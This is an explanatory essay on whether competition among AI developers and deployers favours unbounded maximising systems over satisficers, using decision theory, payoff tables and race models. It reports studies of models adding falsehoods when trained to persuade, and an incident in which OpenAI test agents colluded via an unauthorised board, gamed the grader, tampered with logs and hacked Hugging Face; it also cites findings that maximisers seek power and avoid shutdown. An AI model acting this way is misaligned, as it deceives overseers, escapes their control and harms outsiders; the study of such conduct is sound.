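# Competition between AI developers and whether regulation can prevent a race toward unbounded maximising systems

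## Maximisers, satisficers and the question of competition

Companies that train advanced AI systems (developers) compete with one another, as do companies that only use such systems in their business (deployers). A firm can build an AI system to push a measured quantity, such as sales or clicks, as high as possible, or to stop once the result is good enough. If the first kind earns more, competition may lead firms to deploy it even where they would rather not, because a rival will. Fines, liability and rules on what competitors may agree among themselves could all change these incentives. Assessing whether they would change them enough requires a few terms from decision theory and economics.

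A company might use an AI agent to book travel. If the company asks for the cheapest flight to Lisbon, the agent has a reason to keep searching as long as a lower fare might exist. If the company asks for a safe flight under 500 dollars, the agent can book the first one that fits, say at 430 dollars, and stop, even though another site may have a seat at 390. The first agent is a maximiser, which chooses its actions by seeking the highest attainable value of some objective (here, money saved). The second is a satisficer, which seeks a result that is good enough by a stated standard and then stops. That standard, here a safe flight under 500 dollars, is its aspiration level.

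*Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction*, a post from SatisfIA, a research project on non-maximising agents, uses "maximiser" only for an agent whose decision algorithm takes an objective function and searches for the action with the highest predicted value. Without the search requirement, every agent would count as a maximiser, because for any behaviour one can invent a function afterwards that the behaviour maximises, such as one that scores the action taken as one and every other action as zero.

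An objective is bounded if it has a ceiling. "Arrive by noon", scored one for success and zero for failure, is bounded. An unbounded objective, such as revenue, has no level at which more stops counting as better, and an unbounded maximiser is a maximiser with such an objective. The bound is less certain for finding the cheapest flight. A fare cannot fall below zero, but net cost can, because airlines pay passengers to give up seats on overbooked flights. An agent that scores trips by net cost alone would rank giving up a seat for more than the fare above flying on a free ticket.

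### Simon's satisficing

The idea of satisficing comes from the American economist and political scientist Herbert Simon, who was writing about people and firms. His 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* describes a man selling a house who regards 15,000 dollars as acceptable and anything less as unsatisfactory. A rational seller would still prefer 25,000 dollars to 16,000, but Simon pointed out that offers often arrive one at a time, and the seller must take or refuse each before he sees the next. To set the best acceptance price, he would need to know the probability of every future offer. Instead, he can start with a high price and adjust it as offers come in.

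Simon put the rule in general form in his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978). The decision-maker forms an aspiration about how good an alternative he should find, then searches until he finds one that meets it. With experience, his aspiration rises where good alternatives are plentiful and falls where they are scarce.

Simon argued that people satisfice because maximising takes more calculation than they can do. His 1955 paper estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game allow about 10<sup>24</sup> legal continuations. He reported that, in two positions he tried, looking for a good move instead of the best one could cut the lines to examine to fewer than a hundred. A firm that chose to build a satisficing AI system, by contrast, would be holding back a system that could search further. As computation gets cheaper, Simon's reason for stopping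 early gets weaker, so the firm would need a different one.

### Three things under one name

Writers on AI use "satisficing" for at least three designs that behave differently. Suppose the usual fare is 600 dollars and the company wants to save 100.

In one design, the agent stops as soon as the *expected* saving, the average over possible outcomes weighted by their probability, passes the threshold. Stuart Armstrong discusses this design in the forum post *Satisficers want to become maximisers* and concludes that such agents would tend to become maximisers. A commenter on the post used an example about paperclips to show an odd feature of the design, and the example can be adapted to travel. Suppose a website sells the ticket at the usual 600 dollars with one chance in a thousand of a 200,000-dollar prize. The expected saving is 200 dollars, so the agent may buy the ticket and stop, although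 it will almost certainly have saved nothing.

A second design maximises a capped utility, in which savings above 100 dollars add nothing. The prize draw is now worth only ten cents to the agent (one thousandth of 100 dollars), so an ordinary ticket at 500 dollars beats it. The first agent looks at min(E[saving], 100) and the second at E[min(saving, 100)], where E stands for the expected value. The cap stops the gambling, but the agent is still a maximiser with a bounded objective. If it is 99 per cent sure that the booking is valid, its expected score is 99; if it can become 99.9 per cent sure, the score is 99.9. So it has a reason to keep checking the booking, and perhaps to buy a second ticket in case the first one fails. Armstrong describes the same habit in an agent that obsessively counts the paperclips it has already made.

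The third design aims for a result inside a range. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) give the agent an "aspiration set", a region in which the expected totals of several measured quantities should fall. Their example is an instruction to buy ten pieces of fruit, apples or oranges, for at most one euro each. An eleventh piece of fruit would put the total outside the set, so it would not count as a better result. A range for the average alone still allows gambles, since a prize draw can have any average, but the instruction can also limit the spread. The SatisfIA post does this for a spacecraft that should, on average, be at a given point in a week's time, with a standard deviation of at most 100 kilometres.

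A range usually leaves many acceptable actions, so the agent needs a way to choose among them. Simon's decision-maker takes the first one he finds. Dima and colleagues use this freedom to apply secondary safety criteria that steer the agent towards conservative behaviour, which is much of the design's appeal. A maximiser seldom has this freedom because its best options seldom tie exactly.

How much satisficing restrains a system depends on where its aspiration level is set. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, study a simple learning agent that chooses repeatedly among options with unknown rewards. If its aspiration level lies between the best option and the second best, only the best option meets it, so satisficing is the same as optimising. If no option reaches the level, the agent never stops exploring. Likewise, if the flight agent's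 two lowest fares are 310 and 330 dollars, "under 320 dollars" is an instruction to find the cheapest flight. A firm could therefore deploy a nominal satisficer and make it behave like a maximiser by raising its target.

### Why unbounded pursuit of a proxy is thought dangerous

The fare is a measurable proxy for what the company wants, which is presumably an employee who arrives on time and fit to work, at reasonable cost. The proxy works well enough over most of the range, and avoiding a 900-dollar ticket is good sense. But once the agent has found the ordinary savings, the remaining ones come from options like a third connection at four in the morning or an airline about to go bankrupt. The harder the agent searches, the more likely it is that the winning option scores well for a reason nobody intended. This is one form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being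 a good measure once people make it a target. Dima and colleagues describe the result as specification gaming, in which a system earns a high score in an unintended way, often through extreme or nonsensical actions. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) starts from the same problem in systems that learn from rewards. Every reward in its setting lies between zero and one, so a ceiling on each reward is evidently not a complete cure.

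With very capable systems, the concern goes beyond bad bookings. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites mathematical work showing that, for a wide range of objectives, agents that maximise expected utility seek power over their environment and avoid being shut down, since more resources and time help with almost any goal. These objectives are unbounded in *time*, but not necessarily in value, so a capped objective may still cause trouble if it runs for ever. The danger to people arises if the objective is incompatible with human safety. The SatisfIA researchers doubt that anyone can reliably write down a compatible objective, because people have long disagreed about values and it would be hard to verify that a system follows such a complicated formula. This is a judgement, and they call their own work exploratory, but it explains why they would rather avoid maximisation than look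 for the right thing to maximise.

### The firm and the system

"Maximiser" can describe a firm or an AI system, and much confusion comes from treating the two as the same. Textbook economics treats a firm as a maximiser of profit, which is an unbounded objective. The AI system a firm deploys has a separate objective, such as fares saved or tickets sold, and the two objectives need not match. A profit-maximising travel agency may deploy a satisficer because it would lose clients if it made them spend a night in an airport to save 40 dollars. A family business content with a modest living may deploy a maximiser because that was the product available.

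Real firms may not maximise profit. Simon argued that a firm needs only positive profits to survive, which leaves room for other conduct under monopoly and imperfect competition. That room presumably shrinks as competition increases. It is still prudent here to assume that firms maximise profit, because a rule that makes restraint profitable for such a firm should also work for one that cares somewhat less about money. The two levels, the firm and its AI system, are closest when the firm hands over its strategy to the system as well as its bookings. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* formally models this situation, with AI agents choosing business models for their firms.

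A profit-maximising firm will deploy a maximiser or a satisficer, depending on which earns more. The central question is when the satisficer does, and that depends in part on what other firms do.

### The choice as a table

Suppose two travel agencies, A and B, each choose which kind of booking agent to deploy. The maximising kind provisionally holds seats on dozens of flights while it searches for a better fare, then cancels all but one. This harms other travellers, because flights appear full when they are not. The numbers below are invented and show profit first, then the harm to other travellers.

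| | B deploys a satisficer | B deploys a maximiser |
|---|---|---|
| **A deploys a satisficer** | A 6, B 6; outsiders 0 | A 1, B 9; outsiders −4 |
| **A deploys a maximiser** | A 9, B 1; outsiders −4 | A 3, B 3; outsiders −8 |

In the table, if B deploys a satisficer, A earns 6 by doing the same and 9 by deploying a maximiser, which wins clients from B. If B deploys a maximiser, A earns 1 with a satisficer and 3 with a maximiser. A earns more by maximising in both cases, so maximising is its dominant strategy, meaning the choice that is best for a player whatever the others do. The same is true for B, so both firms deploy maximisers and earn 3 each, although they would earn 6 each if both deployed satisficers.

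That outcome is also an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing only its own choice. If A alone went back to a satisficer, its profit would drop from 3 to 1. Both firms know they would be better off in the top left cell, but neither can get there on its own.

The harm to other travellers is an externality, meaning that it falls on people who have no part in the decision. Neither firm pays for this harm, so it doesn't affect either firm's choice. It is also separate from the problem the firms have with each other. If each firm earned 7 in the bottom right cell, the firms would not regret the outcome or have any reason to want a rule against it, but the other travellers would be as badly off as before.

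An equilibrium does not require a dominant strategy. Suppose that a firm which maximises alone earns 5 instead of 9, perhaps because some clients object. Satisficing is now the better reply to a satisficer (6 against 5), but maximising is still the better reply to a maximiser (3 against 1). The table has two equilibria, one where both firms satisfice and one where both maximise, and each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Restraint can last in such a market as long as the firms trust each other, but a rumour may be enough to end it. If satisficing were dominant, restraint would not depend on trust.

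Much of the discussion of AI developers concerns a race for a prize, such as being first to a more capable system, rather than a steady stream of profit. Models of that race have more parts than a model of a two-firm market, but they rest on the same kind of comparison. In a market of two, satisficing is dominant if a firm earns more with a satisficer than with a maximiser, whether its rival satisfices or maximises. In the original table, a firm earns 6 with a satisficer and 9 with a maximiser when its rival satisfices, and 1 and 3 when its rival maximises. For satisficing to be every firm's best choice, the payoffs must change enough to reverse both comparisons. With more firms, satisficing must earn more for every combination of choices the rivals might make.

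## When markets reward maximising and when they do not

Even a firm without rivals has to decide how hard its AI system should search. Harder search usually earns the firm something, which is the starting point of the argument for maximisers.

### What harder search brings in

Suppose fares for a flight to Lisbon are spread evenly between 300 and 600 dollars. An agent that looks at one fare pays 450 on average. An agent that looks at five and takes the lowest pays 350, and one that looks at nine pays 330. An agent has to look at ninety-nine to bring the average down to 303. Each extra quote saves something, but most of the saving comes from the first few.

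Quotes are seldom free. If each one costs a dollar in computing and delay, the cheapest policy overall is a stopping rule. When the agent's best fare so far is r dollars, one more quote saves an expected (r − 300)²/600 dollars. That equals the cost of the quote when r is about 324, so the agent should book the first fare below 324 dollars. A profit-maximising firm therefore does best with a satisficer whose aspiration level the firm calculates from the cost of search. If a quote costs only a cent, the aspiration level falls to about 302 dollars, and the agent behaves much like a maximiser.

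Language models do not handle this trade-off very well. In *SimulCost* (2026), a benchmark in which models tune physics simulations and every attempt adds to the total cost, experts read the models' reasoning. In some runs, a model reached an acceptable result early but kept looking for the "optimal solution", although its instructions said that all attempts counted towards the cost. In others, a model accepted the first result that passed and missed cheaper ones. Because the errors go in both directions, they look more like poor judgement about when to stop than a settled habit of maximising.

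### When a pushed proxy turns against its owner

A firm may also want its system to stop early even when further search uses no resources, because the quantity the system maximises is only a proxy for what the firm wants. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) formalises this argument. In the model, an owner values several attributes of the world but can include only some of them in an AI system's objective. More of any attribute is better, but resources are limited, so past some point the system can raise one attribute only by lowering another.

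The paper's example is a service that recommends content. The owner's utility is the sum of four values: advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. The squares of these values can add up to no more than 100, which represents users' limited attention and the limited space on the screen. Revenue is easy to measure and engagement quality is measurable at some cost, so the proxy includes these two but leaves out diversity and well-being.

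Suppose the service starts with revenue and engagement at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each. The squares add up to 100, the owner's utility is 16 and the proxy is 2. The system then shifts resources from the second pair to the first. At first this helps the owner. When all four attributes are at 5, utility is 20 and the proxy is 10. But the proxy can still rise to a peak of 14.1, with revenue and engagement at about 7.07 each and the other two at zero (if they can't go lower). The owner's utility is then also 14.1, below the 16 it started at.

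If the system wastes nothing and treats each pair evenly, a proxy value of p gives the owner a utility of p + √(200 − p²). Any target for p between 2 and 14 therefore leaves the owner better off than at the start, while maximising p leaves the owner worse off. The owner does not need to know that 10 is the best target, because a satisficer with a target of 6 or 13 would still comfortably beat the maximiser.

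Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain the turning point with a ratio they call sensitivity, which is the utility added by a little more of an attribute divided by the amount of the limited resource it uses. In the example, an attribute at level s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s). At the start that is 0.5 for revenue and about 0.07 for well-being, so the owner gains a good deal when the system gives up well-being for revenue. The ratios are equal when both attributes reach 5, and each further trade lowers the owner's utility. Choosing a different proxy does not avoid the problem. They tried every pair of the four attributes, and utility ended below its starting point each time.

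They also prove two general results. First, if the process settles, every attribute outside the objective ends at its lowest possible value, because the system could otherwise trade what remains of it for a little more of the proxy. This need not be a disaster if the lowest value is tolerable. The second result gives the conditions under which optimisation eventually pushes the owner's utility below any given level. Moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. In the example, the floor of zero limits the loss to about two points, but the loss could be much larger if an attribute could fall to minus 1,000.

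An owner has other remedies besides a satisficer. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the owner gains if the system can hold the omitted attributes constant, though they concede that this is hard when there are many attributes and some are unknown. The owner can also revise the objective at regular intervals, each time adding the attributes that currently matter most, or switch the system off. This produces steady improvement as long as the system wastes no resources and moves slowly compared with its supervisors. A firm that watches closely could thus run a maximiser up to a proxy value of 10 and stop it there. A satisficer has the stopping point built in, which helps the firm more the faster the system works.

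### How much of the damage returns to the firm

Unlike the owner in this model, a firm usually does not bear every loss. Only some of the users who dislike a duller or nastier service will leave, and part of the harm falls on people who never used it. The example can allow for this by letting the firm earn the whole of the proxy but only a share w of the value of diversity and well-being, so that its profit is p + w√(200 − p²).

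| Share of the omitted value that reaches the firm | Most profitable target | Targets that earn more than the maximiser | Gain at the best target |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10 | 2 to 14.1 | 41% |
| Half | 12.6 | 8.5 to 14.1 | 12% |
| One tenth | 14.07 | 13.9 to 14.1 | 0.5% |
| None | 14.1 (the maximum) | none | none |

If half of the omitted value reaches the firm, satisficing still earns more than maximising over a wide range of targets. If only a tenth reaches it, satisficing earns half a per cent more, and only if the firm sets its target within a very narrow band. A firm that bears none of the loss should maximise. The travel agents that block seats on dozens of flights bear none of the loss to other travellers, who are not their clients and cannot take their business elsewhere.

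Advertising revenue arrives this quarter, but disappointed users may take two years to leave. A firm that is short of cash, or that expects a rival to have taken the market by then, will give the later loss little weight, so its w is smaller than a patient observer would estimate.

### Whether markets weed out firms that do not maximise

An owner may misjudge all this, or may prefer a quiet life. Two well-known essays argue that the owner's opinions hardly matter, because markets decide which firms remain. The American economist Armen Alchian argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) that nobody facing uncertainty knows which action will be most profitable. Firms that make positive profits survive, whatever their reasons for acting as they did, and others imitate them. Milton Friedman went further in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953). He argued that firms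 that act as profit maximisers would, even from habit or luck, prosper and gain the resources to expand, while other firms lose theirs. He concluded that economists may therefore treat firms as if they maximised.

People often cite Alchian and Friedman together, but Alchian's test is easier to pass. As in Simon's argument, a firm needs only a positive profit to survive, and a satisficing firm can earn one as long as its rivals leave some profit in the market. Friedman's conclusion requires competition so strong that a firm making anything less than the best choice loses money, or at least grows more slowly and eventually fails.

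Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner found a problem with even the strong version. In *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (1999), they model a firm with a cash reserve, uncertain earnings and owners who want the largest expected stream of dividends, with later dividends counting for less. Once the reserve is large enough, such owners would rather take further cash as dividends than keep it to cover losses. But a firm with a limited reserve will eventually meet a run of losses long enough to bankrupt it. A firm that pays out less than its owners would like can let the reserve grow, and it has some chance of never failing.

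In an invented example, a firm each year gains 5 million dollars with probability 0.6 or loses 5 million with probability 0.4. It pays out everything above a reserve of 20 million. Starting from a full reserve, four bad years in a row would ruin it. The chance of that in the next four years is about 2.6 per cent, but over enough time ruin is certain. A firm that starts with the same 20 million and keeps all its earnings has a (0.4/0.6)⁴, or about 20 per cent, chance of ever failing. Dutta and Radner conclude that after a long time practically all the surviving firms will be ones that did not maximise profit.

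The result may hold only over decades or centuries, so it offers little reassurance about a contest that could end in a few years. The survivors are also cautious about cash, but they could still run a very aggressive AI system.

Mark Schaffer's objection applies to markets with few firms. His *Are Profit-Maximisers the Best Survivors?* (1989) starts from the fact that a firm with market power can affect its rivals' profits as well as its own. In a Cournot market, firms choose how much to sell, and the total determines the price. Suppose two such firms sell the same product, each unit costs 20 dollars to make, and the price is 80 dollars minus the total number of units on sale. If both maximise profit, each sells 20 units at 40 dollars and earns 400 dollars.

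If one of them sells 30 units instead, the price drops to 30 dollars, so the aggressive firm earns 300 dollars and the other earns 200. The aggressive firm has given up 100 dollars of profit and reduced its rival's by 200. If the market removes the less profitable firm, or investors move their money to the more profitable one, the aggressive firm survives although it did not maximise profit. Selling more keeps giving a relative advantage until both firms sell 30 units, at which point the price is 20 dollars and neither makes a profit.

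The firms that survive in Dutta and Radner's model hold back more than a profit maximiser would, while those that survive in Schaffer's compete harder than one. Schaffer's model seems closer to a market with a few large AI developers, at least if their investors compare them with one another. The effect he describes nearly vanishes in a market of hundreds of firms, because no single firm can harm another much.

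### Giving an agent a goal other than profit

In the same market, an owner who cares only about profit may want an agent with a different goal. John Vickers, in *Delegation and the Theory of the Firm* (1985), and Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd, in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987), studied owners who choose their managers' goals before the managers compete, which economists call strategic delegation. Suppose each owner can tell its agent to maximise either profit or profit plus a bonus of 12 dollars for every unit sold. The table shows the owners' profits, excluding the bonus.

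| | B's agent maximises profit | B's agent also gets the sales bonus |
|---|---|---|
| **A's agent maximises profit** | A 400, B 400 | A 256, B 448 |
| **A's agent also gets the sales bonus** | A 448, B 256 | A 288, B 288 |

With the bonus, A's agent acts as if a unit cost 8 dollars instead of 20. If only A uses it, A's agent sells 28 units, and B's agent anticipates this and cuts back to 16. The price is 36 dollars, and A earns 448 dollars, more than it would with an agent that maximised only profit. Using the bonus is a dominant strategy for both owners, so both adopt it, and each earns 288 dollars instead of 400. The payoffs have the same structure as those in the booking-agent table, although both owners wanted only profit.

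A's gain depends entirely on B knowing about the bonus. If B's agent does not know and goes on selling 20 units, A's agent sells 26, the price is 34 and A earns 364, less than the 400 it would have earned without the bonus. B must also believe that A won't quietly withdraw the instruction. Using AI systems could make this easier or harder to believe. A firm could publish its system's instructions or let outsiders inspect them, which is harder to do with a manager's private ambitions, but it could also change the instructions overnight.

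In strategic delegation, an agent with a fixed sales target works at least as well as a maximiser that always pursues more sales. An owner in this market profits from being visibly committed, and a satisficer can be as committed as a maximiser. If A's owner tells the agent to sell exactly 30 units, and B's owner sees this, B's best reply is 15 units. The price is then 35 and A earns 450. If both owners instead fix their agents at 20 units, each earns 400, and neither can gain by switching to a more aggressive agent, because the other's output would not fall in response.

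Fershtman and Judd found that the result reverses when firms sell somewhat different products and compete by setting prices. An owner then wants an agent that is *less* keen on sales, since the rival will respond to a higher price by raising its own. Visible restraint therefore raises the owner's profit, partly at the customers' expense.

### Competitors that want only to grow

In all these models, someone wants profit or what it can buy. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith instead considers competitors that want only growth. His July 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, is about the very long run and covers wars and the settlement of other galaxies as well as markets. He describes the talk as abstract and defines many terms loosely, but one of his distinctions is useful here.

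When competition leaves everyone worse off, as it does the two owners with their sales bonuses, the remedy is coordination, however hard that is in practice. Another problem, which remains even when competition wastes nothing, concerns the "strategy-stealing assumption" that Carlsmith takes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. The assumption is that good values are not a handicap in themselves, because anyone who holds them can copy everything a ruthless competitor does and use the resources gained differently at the end. Under this assumption, a utilitarian and a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips would gather resources in exactly the same way.

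Carlsmith's counterexample is locusts, his term for value systems whose only goals are to grow and to consume resources as fast as possible. A locust might burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent faster. A competitor that wanted the galaxy for some purpose, even for paperclips, could not copy this without destroying what it was competing for. It also could not make a deal with the locust, because the locust has no use for the resources a deal would save.

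A satisficing AI system has a milder version of this handicap. Carlsmith distinguishes the difficulty of getting an AI system to pursue the right goal from the competitive disadvantage of the goal itself. Better engineering could remove the difficulty but not the disadvantage, because an owner who asks a system for less will sometimes get less.

How much this matters depends on whether the faster competitor can take what the slower one holds. A commenter on the transcript thought it perhaps 80 per cent likely that defence is easier than attack in space, which would mean that unrestrained locusts reduce the future's expected value by about a fifth. These are guesses, and Carlsmith leaves open whether anyone should expect such value systems to exist. He still concludes that the best futures would need considerable limits on such competition, despite the risks of imposing them. Similarly, in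 a market, a firm that grows more slowly may be unable to keep its customers if they can switch quickly or if a larger user base makes the product better.

### What trained models do when they compete for an audience

The arguments so far concern imagined firms. The experiments below test AI systems, but none puts a model in charge of a business, unlike various pricing experiments and Vending-Bench, which simulates a vending-machine company.

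In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for products listed on Amazon, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. Each task had 1,024 items for training and 1,024 for testing. For every training item, a model wrote two versions of the text, and GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty customers, voters or readers, each with a different persona, who chose between them.

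El and Zou used two training methods. The first trained the model to imitate the version of a message that most of the audience preferred. The second also trained it to predict what the audience would say about both versions. GPT-4o then compared the finished messages with the original product description, biography or article and flagged false or harmful content. The table gives results for the second method. A gain of 5 points means that the trained model won 55 per cent of its contests against the untrained one.

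| Task and model | Gain in win rate (points) | False content before training | False content after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |

False content rose in five of the six rows, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one sales pitch, the trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, a material not mentioned in the product description. El and Zou found that the gain extended beyond simulated customers to people, who preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 per cent.

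The abstract makes the relation between winning and falsehood look tighter than it is. For elections, it pairs Llama's 4.9-point gain with a 22.3 per cent rise in disinformation that came from Qwen under the other training method, where the gain was only 2.4 points. In two of the six rows, success and falsehood did not rise together. Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate with almost no gain in sales, and Llama's posts became more popular while containing less false content. Some of the increase in falsehood may also come from fine-tuning itself, since the comparison is with models that had no further training.

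The experiment is evidence of pressure toward maximising, but little evidence of maximising itself. The training kept the better of two messages, which is about as light as selection can be, and the finished model wrote its pitch without searching for the best one. Even so, this selection changed the models' behaviour, and people rewarded the result. The experiment also leaves out the forces that might restrain a real seller. No customer found that the case was not silicone and sent it back, so in the terms of the extended example, the share of the damage that returned to the seller was zero.

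### Whether models keep to bounded goals

A firm that decides to deploy a satisficer also needs one that stays within its bounds. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether two small commercial models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, would do so. In one test, the model had to keep a quantity near a target while random changes pushed it up and down. At each of 100 steps, the model chose how much to add. It earned a point for every unit added and lost ten points for every unit of deviation once the quantity was more than ten away from the target. Each model had ten trials of each test and could see the full history of its actions and rewards.

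Both models mostly succeeded when they had one quantity to manage. When they had two independent quantities, they often managed well for a while and then let one quantity grow out of control. In the most extreme example, GPT-4o mini added 15 units, then 20, 25, 30 and 35, and kept increasing the amount with a few interruptions. By step 99 it was adding 325 units at a time, and the quantity was 10,984 above its target of 100.

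Judging by the rewards, such behaviour does not look like maximising, although Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare it to a runaway optimiser. At step 99 the model gained 325 points for the units it added and lost almost 110,000 for the excess. A maximiser of those rewards would have stopped adding units at once. In another test, Claude 3.5 Haiku divided ten units per step between two totals, and each added unit earned less as its total grew. It ended one trial by putting all ten units into the first total, which had reached 1,066, while the second stood at 154. Those units earned about 0.9 points, but in the second total they would have earned about 6.3 and also reduced a separate penalty for imbalance.

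These models were therefore failing to maximise what the test rewarded. Their behaviour was unbounded, which is dangerous in a system that manages money or medicine, but it shows little sign of a search for the highest value. A sequence that rises by five each time looks more like a model continuing its own recent pattern. Pihlakas and Kuriakose list this "self-imitation" among the possible causes, along with a default toward unbounded maximisation, and do not claim to know the mechanism. They publish selected examples instead of failure rates, and some trials went well throughout.

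Larger models may be better at sustaining a shared resource. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) placed groups of identical models in a simulated fishery, sharing a stock of fish for twelve months. Groups of GPT-4o, GPT-4o-Turbo and DeepSeek-V3 kept the stock alive for the whole period. Groups of GPT-4o-mini and several other models did not, and the failing groups typically took more than 70 per cent of the fish in the first harvest. But GPT-4o-mini tended to take too little in the *BioBlue* test, where a model manages a renewable resource alone, so it probably has no stable inclination to take as much as it can.

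### The Hugging Face incident

The clearest case of hard optimisation happened outside any study designed to examine it. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the agents' conduct. Two of the investigators work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the third works for the safety group Redwood Research. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices.

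About 1,200 agents ran in separate closed environments but found a way to communicate through an unauthorised message board. According to Greenblatt (2026), they had a universal method of cheating on the test within four hours. The program that marks the test would not necessarily accept the false results, so the agents worked together for days on ways to trick it and also tried to tamper with logs.

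This incident is much closer to maximising than anything in *Moloch's Bargain* or *BioBlue*. The agents tried one method after another to get a measured result. They harmed Hugging Face, which had no part in the test, by treating it as a means to that result. But a test score normally has a ceiling, so the agents need not have been *unbounded* maximisers. An agent with the bounded goal of passing might have done the same if cheating looked like the surest way to pass.

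The incident also provides little evidence about markets, since no customer paid for the hack and no rival lost business through it. Competition could have contributed indirectly, if the wish for better scores led OpenAI to train its models in a way that rewarded such persistence. METR wants investigators of such incidents to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The hack is evidence of what agents will do for a score, but its link to competition remains a conjecture until someone traces the cause.

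## Why developers who prefer caution may still race

In several models of a race that only one developer can win, the developers take risks they would all rather avoid.

These models compare safe and unsafe development, not satisficers and maximisers. A developer can spend time and money on precautions, or skip them and move faster. The results apply to maximisers only if building an unbounded maximiser is the fast, unsafe choice. That is plausible if keeping a system within bounds takes extra work or reduces performance. But a developer could test a maximiser for a year before releasing it, or rush out a satisficer that does not stay within its bounds.

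### A race that the top score wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI system. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ. It then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's system succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, regardless of the other teams' precautions.

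A team's utility is 1 if its own system succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival's system succeeds. The number e, called enmity, runs from 0 (the team does not care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and his co-authors thought this close to the state of AI research in 2013, because people knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. If all teams choose the same safety s, each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one of them cuts its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth se to it, so it gains εse/µ. It also loses ε/n, because it now runs a higher risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway. Cutting stops paying when the two amounts are equal, which happens at

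s = µ/(en),

or at total safety if µ/(en) is above 1. The probability of a disaster is then 1 − µ/(en).

With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, both teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of a disaster is 50 per cent. Each team's expected utility is 0.25. If both chose total safety, each would still win half the time, and its expected utility would be 0.5. Neither team can bring about that outcome alone, because the main effect of raising its own safety is to make its rival more likely to win.

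Under the formula, a larger µ would help because capability would then decide the race and teams would gain little by skipping precautions. Lower enmity would also help because it makes losing less painful, and with e = 0.5 the two teams in the example choose total safety. Armstrong and his co-authors suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing technology or merging projects.

If all teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable team always wins, but its lead over the second team, Δ, limits how safe it can be. The second team could overtake a leader with safety s by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. If the enmity between teams is e, the second team prefers to let the leader win as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, so the leader can choose a safety level of up to Δ/e without being overtaken. With full enmity (e = 1) and a lead of 0.3, the leader is certain to win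 but still runs a 70 per cent risk of disaster, because any more caution would tempt the second team to overtake.

The table gives the probability of disaster for µ = 1, calculated from the model's formulas.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
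| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every row, teams are safest when they don't know where they stand relative to each other. A team that knows it is weak has little chance of winning without taking risks, and teams that know they are close lead each other to cut safety. Developers can now see roughly where they stand from published test scores, so the right-hand column probably describes them better than it did in 2013. Secrecy would not be a simple remedy, though, because it also makes it harder for teams to trust each other and reach agreements.

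### A race run in rounds

Teams in this first model choose their level of safety only once. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models two developers who choose again in every round and can see what the other has done. Safe work takes W rounds to reach a prize B. Unsafe work is s times as fast (s now stands for speed), avoids a safety cost c in each round, and earns a larger share of b, the income from the developers' products along the way. A developer that always works unsafely has a probability p of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. If it works unsafely half the time, it runs half that risk. A developer working unsafely may also be found out and lose that round's income, but this sanction has little effect when the race is short.

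If the prize is large and near, income along the way hardly matters, and four payoffs describe the race. Two safe developers share the prize, so each earns B/2W per round. Two unsafe developers share it too but finish s times as fast, so each earns (1 − p)sB/2W per round on average, where p is the chance of disaster. An unsafe developer facing a safe one takes the whole prize, worth (1 − p)sB/W per round, and the safe one gets almost nothing. The table shows one developer's payoffs when B/W is 100 and unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast.

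| Risk of disaster | Both safe | Safe against unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 0 | 120 | 60 |
| 50% | 50 | 0 | 75 | 37.5 |
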